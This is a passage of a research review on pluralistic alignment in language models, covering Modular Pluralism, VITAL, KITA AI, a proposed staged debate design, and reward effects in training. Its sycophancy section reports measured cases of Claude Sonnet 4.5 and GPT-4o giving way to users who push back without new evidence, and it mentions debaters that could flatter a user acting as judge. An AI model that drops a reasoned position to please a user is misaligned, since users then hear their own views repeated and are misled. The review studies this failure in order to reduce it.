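*Modular Pluralism* (2024) introduced a method that can serve any of the three goals. A large main model works with six smaller community models, each trained further on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news or social media. Every community model writes a comment on the user's question, and the main model uses the comments differently depending on the goal.

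For an Overton answer, the main model summarises all six comments. For a steerable answer, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested attribute and bases its reply on that one. For a distributional answer, it reads one comment at a time and gives each possible answer a probability. The method then combines the results:

*d* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w*<sub>*i*</sub> *d*<sub>*i*</sub>

Here *d*<sub>*i*</sub> is the main model's distribution after it reads the comment from community *i*, and *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is that community's share of the population. Suppose two communities make up 60% and 40% of the population, and the main model supports a law with probability 0.9 after reading the first community's comment and 0.2 after reading the second's. The combined probability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

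Coverage of relevant values rose by 68.5% on average, but from a low starting point. With ChatGPT as the main model, the summaries still covered only 29% of the values on a reference list. In the steerable tests, ChatGPT correctly judged whether a value supports an action, opposes it or could do either 73.0% of the time, compared with 65.9% when researchers simply prompted it for diverse views. In the distributional tests, its average distance from national survey results fell from 0.390 to 0.316.

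The final summaries also included only 51.2% of the community models' comments on average, and about a third of their sentences contained content that no community model had supplied.

### Does it work on health questions?

*VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) tested Modular Pluralism on contested health questions, such as whether to refuse a vaccine, and compared it with a one-line instruction to reflect diverse values. The instruction gave better Overton coverage with all eight aligned models, meaning versions trained on human preferences. It covered 23% to 41% of the relevant values, while Modular Pluralism covered 15% to 25%. Modular Pluralism did better with two of the eight unaligned versions. Prompting or no special method also gave the best steerable results. Modular Pluralism was more competitive on the distributional questions, where it sometimes came first.

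Answer length explains part of the Overton result. The automatic scorer checks one sentence at a time, so a longer answer has more chances to match a value. ChatGPT wrote an average of 11.6 sentences when prompted for diversity and 5.2 under Modular Pluralism. Dividing coverage by the number of sentences puts Modular Pluralism ahead for six of the eight aligned models. This correction is crude because later sentences tend to repeat earlier ones, but it makes plain prompting's lead look less decisive.

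The six community comments together covered 47.8% of the values, while no aligned model's final summary covered more than about 25%. The comments score higher partly because they contain more sentences, but much of the drop probably happened when the main model condensed them. A debate avoids that step if the judge reads each debater directly.

The choice of voices also matters. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) replaced Modular Pluralism's fixed communities with personas created for each question and reported better results in all three modes.

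### KITA AI: from roster to report

Modular Pluralism's community models never respond to one another. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-part system for policymakers in which community models do.

Given a policy scenario, a language model first proposes personas for the people affected and gives each one a demographic background and a system of values. Users can also supply the personas themselves.

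The personas then make proposals, each with a claim, its evidence and the reasoning that connects them. An objection must quote the argument it attacks, and leaving an objection unanswered concedes it. The system records these moves in a graph of which arguments support or attack which, and uses it to check whether any proposal has survived.

Finally, one or more report modules assess the proposals by different standards, such as a philosophical tradition or the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. If the personas haven't converged, the report sets out their positions and reasons, and Mayoral-Macau and colleagues count this as a valid result.

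The concession rule makes a short speaking time even more damaging. In the gun control debate, a debater with only 90 words to argue for a ban would run out of space and so concede most objections, even if good answers existed.

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues design the roster on the premise that a missing voice cannot be recovered later. Wu and Bodhwani make the same point about weights, which can only redistribute influence among the views already present. The premise holds if the process runs only once. If readers can report that their view is absent, the system can recover it by running another debate. *Modular Pluralism* offers some support for repairing the roster. Adding a community model for Asian or African culture brought the system's answers 5.2% and 6.7% closer, respectively, to surveys in those regions.

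KITA AI's default roster is still a weak point because it comes from a language model. In Poole-Dayan and colleagues' survey, eight chatbots together failed to satisfy the holders of nearly a third of the viewpoints.

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues tried three uses: analysing new policies, reproducing past policy debates with web searches restricted to earlier dates, and changing the details of past cases to see whether the proposals changed. They give no scores for any of these uses, so it is unknown whether the rosters are complete, whether the people represented would accept the arguments, or whether the reports help policymakers make better decisions. They warn that the output is no substitute for consulting the population.

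### A staged design

The three goals compete when they all try to settle the same decision. Giving each a different job removes much of the conflict:

1. **Admission follows the Overton goal.** The designer collects positions from a survey and from specialists, then admits each one that has enough support or enough evidence. The threshold and the rejected positions are public.
2. **Advocacy follows the steerable goal.** Each admitted position gets its own debater, with the same number of words and a collection of reasons from people who hold the position.
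3. **Reporting follows the distributional goal.** The final record gives each position's survey share beside its arguments. The judge assesses the arguments before seeing the shares, so popularity can't affect that assessment.

In a debate on gun control, six debaters would each get 500 words. The record would then list 61% support for stricter laws, 3% for a ban, and the shares for the other four positions in between. The judge would state which arguments withstood rebuttal and where the sides still disagree, because judges who have to compare two sides rarely conclude that a question is open.

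The staged design combines existing ideas, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The most similar published proposal, a pipeline by Ratto and colleagues, is also conceptual. It moves from choosing roles to deliberation, then to weighting and an audit. Expertise, fairness and popularity would all affect its weights, whereas the staged design keeps survey shares out of the debate altogether.

Some evidence supports individual stages. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) argues that agreement is a failure in a policy simulation, because the purpose is to find out where different values lead. Using a different language model for each set of values greatly reduced artificial agreement in both scenarios tested, although the models were small. Kim and colleagues found that switching models added few new reasons to essays, so using different models may help debaters keep their positions distinct without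 adding many new arguments.

Adding a viewpoint can also change how a debate ends. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), an empiricist and a supernaturalist debated free will and finished with widely scattered beliefs. When a phenomenologist, who reasons from lived experience, joined them, the debaters' final beliefs were closer together. But adding a third debater also tripled the number of exchanges, from about 50 to 150, so the extra discussion may have caused the change.

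### Where the stages conflict

Suppose the debater for a ban makes an argument that none of the other five can answer. The judge records this, and the report shows 3% support for a ban beside the strongest argument in the debate. Some readers will dismiss the argument because so few people support a ban, while others will ignore the 3%, reasoning that survey participants had never heard the argument.

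The record should include both the argument and the 3% figure. If the decision is important enough, the designer can ask a new sample of people to read the debate and then answer the survey question. A rise from 3% to 15% would suggest that the argument persuades other people too, not only the judge. No change would suggest that most people weigh the values differently from the judge, or that the judge overrated the argument.

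The same example shows why it is hard to decide in advance which positions to admit. With a 5% threshold, the ban gets a debater only if someone recognises beforehand that the arguments for it are strong, but a designer can't know how an argument will fare before anyone makes it. One safeguard that takes little extra work is a preliminary round in which every rejected position gets a short statement, and the judge can admit any that raises a point the others have missed.

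A user may also request a view from outside the reasonable range, such as the case for letting children buy handguns, a policy no survey participant supports. The steerable goal favours granting the request, while the Overton goal favours refusing it. It is reasonable to add the debater for a private user, as long as the record labels the position as user-requested and without survey support. A public report shouldn't count that debater towards the range of views.

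Harmful requests need a stricter rule. Ratto and colleagues would let a system treat the views in such requests as risks or objections. When the system excludes a claim, it should identify the claim, state the safety rule or right that justified excluding it, and record whether the decision came from a policy, an expert or another person.

Even when a debate includes a position, the model arguing for it can misrepresent it, since models often exaggerate moderate stances. Before the debate starts, a few people who hold each position could read its opening statement and rewrite it if it doesn't represent them.

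### How the purpose changes the governing goal

The stages don't matter equally for every use.

| Purpose | Governing goal | Who can add positions | Use of survey shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising one person | Steerable | The person, alongside any required safety role | Background information |
| Training a general assistant | Overton | The developer, from surveys and specialists | Checking which groups the feedback leaves out |
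| Informing public policy | Overton for the debate, distributional for the report | Anyone the policy affects | Published beside each position |

**Advising one person.** Ratto and colleagues give the example of a patient with worsening chronic pain whose next specialist appointment is six weeks away and who can't afford more time off work. Their system would include a clinician, a patient advocate and someone responsible for allocating appointments fairly. It would give priority to signs of medical danger, then use the patient's circumstances to choose among the safe options. It might advise the patient to contact the clinic for reassessment and suggest ways to minimize time off work.

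The steerable goal takes priority here because the patient's own situation determines which perspectives are useful. A survey showing that 70% of patients would wait (an invented figure) would do little to help this patient decide. But some perspectives have to remain whatever the user requests, so the patient shouldn't be able to remove the clinician to get a more convenient answer.

**Training a model.** A debate's verdict can also serve as a reward during training, and here a proportional verdict has a surprising effect. Suppose the judge rewards one answer on gun control each time, and each position wins as often as its share of survey participants. A model that gives answers in the same proportions earns an average reward of:

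0.61² + 0.14² + 0.10² + 0.07² + 0.05² + 0.03² ≈ 0.41

A model that always answers "stricter laws" gets a reward of 0.61. Training that maximises reward therefore pushes the model to give the majority answer every time, even though the judge's verdicts match the population perfectly. The penalty developers often add to keep a model close to its starting point would soften this effect, but it wouldn't make the model's answers match the survey shares. To match a population, training has to compare the model's whole distribution of answers with people's, as several methods surveyed by Wu and Bodhwani do.

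Unlike a survey simulator, a general assistant should give someone who asks once about gun control the main positions, rather than one chosen at random. Its training should therefore follow the Overton goal and reward it for representing each admitted position accurately, much as Fu and colleagues reward matches to a reference list. Wrongly admitting or excluding a position is more serious in training than in a single debate, because the model carries the mistake into every later conversation.

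Developers must also decide whose feedback to collect. If they collect 1,000 human comparisons, splitting them by population share gives supporters of a ban 30, while splitting them equally among viewpoints gives supporters about 167. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) allocates feedback among personas according to a stated priority about whose supervision most needs to improve. Setting that priority requires a value judgement that can't be derived from population shares.

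A legislator using a debate to inform public policy needs to know both the arguments and how many people hold each view, so the debate should aim for both Overton and distributional pluralism. Steerable pluralism, which would fit the debate to the legislator's own requests, should count for less because the policy affects other people.

The positions and shares also have to come from people. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reviews 1,980 discussions in groups of five AI agents on 12 topics from citizens' assemblies, where ordinary residents meet to consider a public question. The agents matched people in how respectfully they argued and how well they gave reasons, but their groups started with about a third of the diversity of human assemblies. Discussion brought people's views closer together but moved the agents' further apart. Giving the agents personas didn't reproduce the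 human pattern.

Flechtner concludes that models can support human reasoning on such questions but shouldn't act as deliberators themselves. Anthis and colleagues are more optimistic about agents that represent people, but they also recommend using them to amplify human input rather than replace it.

Someone also has to decide what happens when disagreement remains. *Value-Preserving Architectures for Agentic AI Systems* (Pesare, Hose et al., 2026) proposes a design with no central coordinator, in which every agent talks directly to every other. If the agents can't reach a well-founded compromise, the system passes the remaining disagreement to a human user to decide. Leaving the decision to a person suits public policy, but the system also nudges agents towards compromise when discussion stalls. Models already tend to give up minority positions under much weaker pressure, so a policy debate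 should probably leave out the nudges. The paper presents the design as a vision and doesn't measure how it performs.

### What if the model gives in to its user?

All three goals concern which views a model or debate represents. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue that representation isn't enough, because a model may give a balanced first answer and then abandon it when the user complains. If it does this with everyone, its answers will look diverse across the population, while each user hears only their own opinion repeated.

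They want models to do three things: admit that a view is partial, point out when it conflicts with other reasonable views, and change position only for good reasons. They call the last of these repair. Their score for a conversation averages this product over every turn in which the user applies pressure:

*S* × *G* × *R*

*S* is 1 if the model marks its view as partial, and *G* is 1 if it brings up the conflict. Each is 0 otherwise. *R* is 1 if the model holds its position with a justification or changes it for a good reason, 0.5 if the reasons are mixed, and 0 if it just gives in. A model that gets 0 on any of the three therefore scores 0 for that turn.

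Vishwarupe and colleagues wrote 198 short conversations in which a user makes a claim, gets the model's answer, and then insists without offering new evidence. In one, a user calls mandatory voting authoritarian and then demands agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73.2% of conversations and had an average score of 0.21. GPT-4o, which was tested on 100 of the conversations, moved towards the user's view in 81.4% and had an average score of 0.14. Claude scored highest on disputed factual claims (0.34) and lowest on personal relationships (0.14), where there is usually no fact the model can cite.

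A third of the users' claims were broadly correct, and moving towards a correct claim isn't necessarily a failure. But this can't explain the whole result, because even if Claude moved towards the user in all 66 of those conversations, it must also have done so in about 79 (60%) of the other 132. The low share of well-reasoned changes (18.4% for Claude) is less informative, because users offered no new arguments and so gave the model little basis for such a change. The study is also small, its conversations are deliberately confrontational, and both models are old by late 2026.

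The objection is correct about a single assistant, but a debate partly addresses it. A debater assigned to one side has no reason to drop an argument because the user dislikes it, and the debate can finish before the user responds. However, debaters with access to the user's views may still adapt their arguments to please the user as judge. The problem also returns after the debate, when the user asks an assistant to explain the result and then pushes back.

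Designers can reduce the risk by keeping the original record on screen. If the user offers a new argument, a debater should answer it and the record should show what changed and why. Vishwarupe and colleagues similarly suggest that chatbots display the earlier position beside the revised one.

A model that resists pressure from the user may still leave out viewpoints. It could defend its answer honestly and yet have learned only two of the six positions on gun control. A debate needs both resistance to pressure and coverage of viewpoints, and a designer can test for both by checking which positions remain in the model's explanation after the user has demanded agreement.

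### The missing comparison

Searches of the literature up to December 2026 found no experiment that compares the three goals as rules for choosing a debate's positions. *Modular Pluralism* and *VITAL* compare methods for achieving each goal, and their models answer questions without debating. The free-will study changes the roster but doesn't use any of the three goals to choose it.

A fair experiment would change only the rule for choosing positions and keep the questions, models, judge and total number of words the same. Deciding what to measure is the hard part. An Overton roster will naturally do best on coverage, and a distributional roster on matching a survey, so neither score can show which rule is better.

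One candidate is the Deliberative Reason Index, which Flechtner uses to evaluate group discussions. It compares how much two people agree about the relevant considerations with how much they agree about policy. A group scores well if people with similar reasons favour similar policies, even when the group remains divided. Researchers could survey people before and after they read each kind of debate. They could also ask readers to describe the positions they reject, then ask people who hold those positions whether the descriptions are fair.
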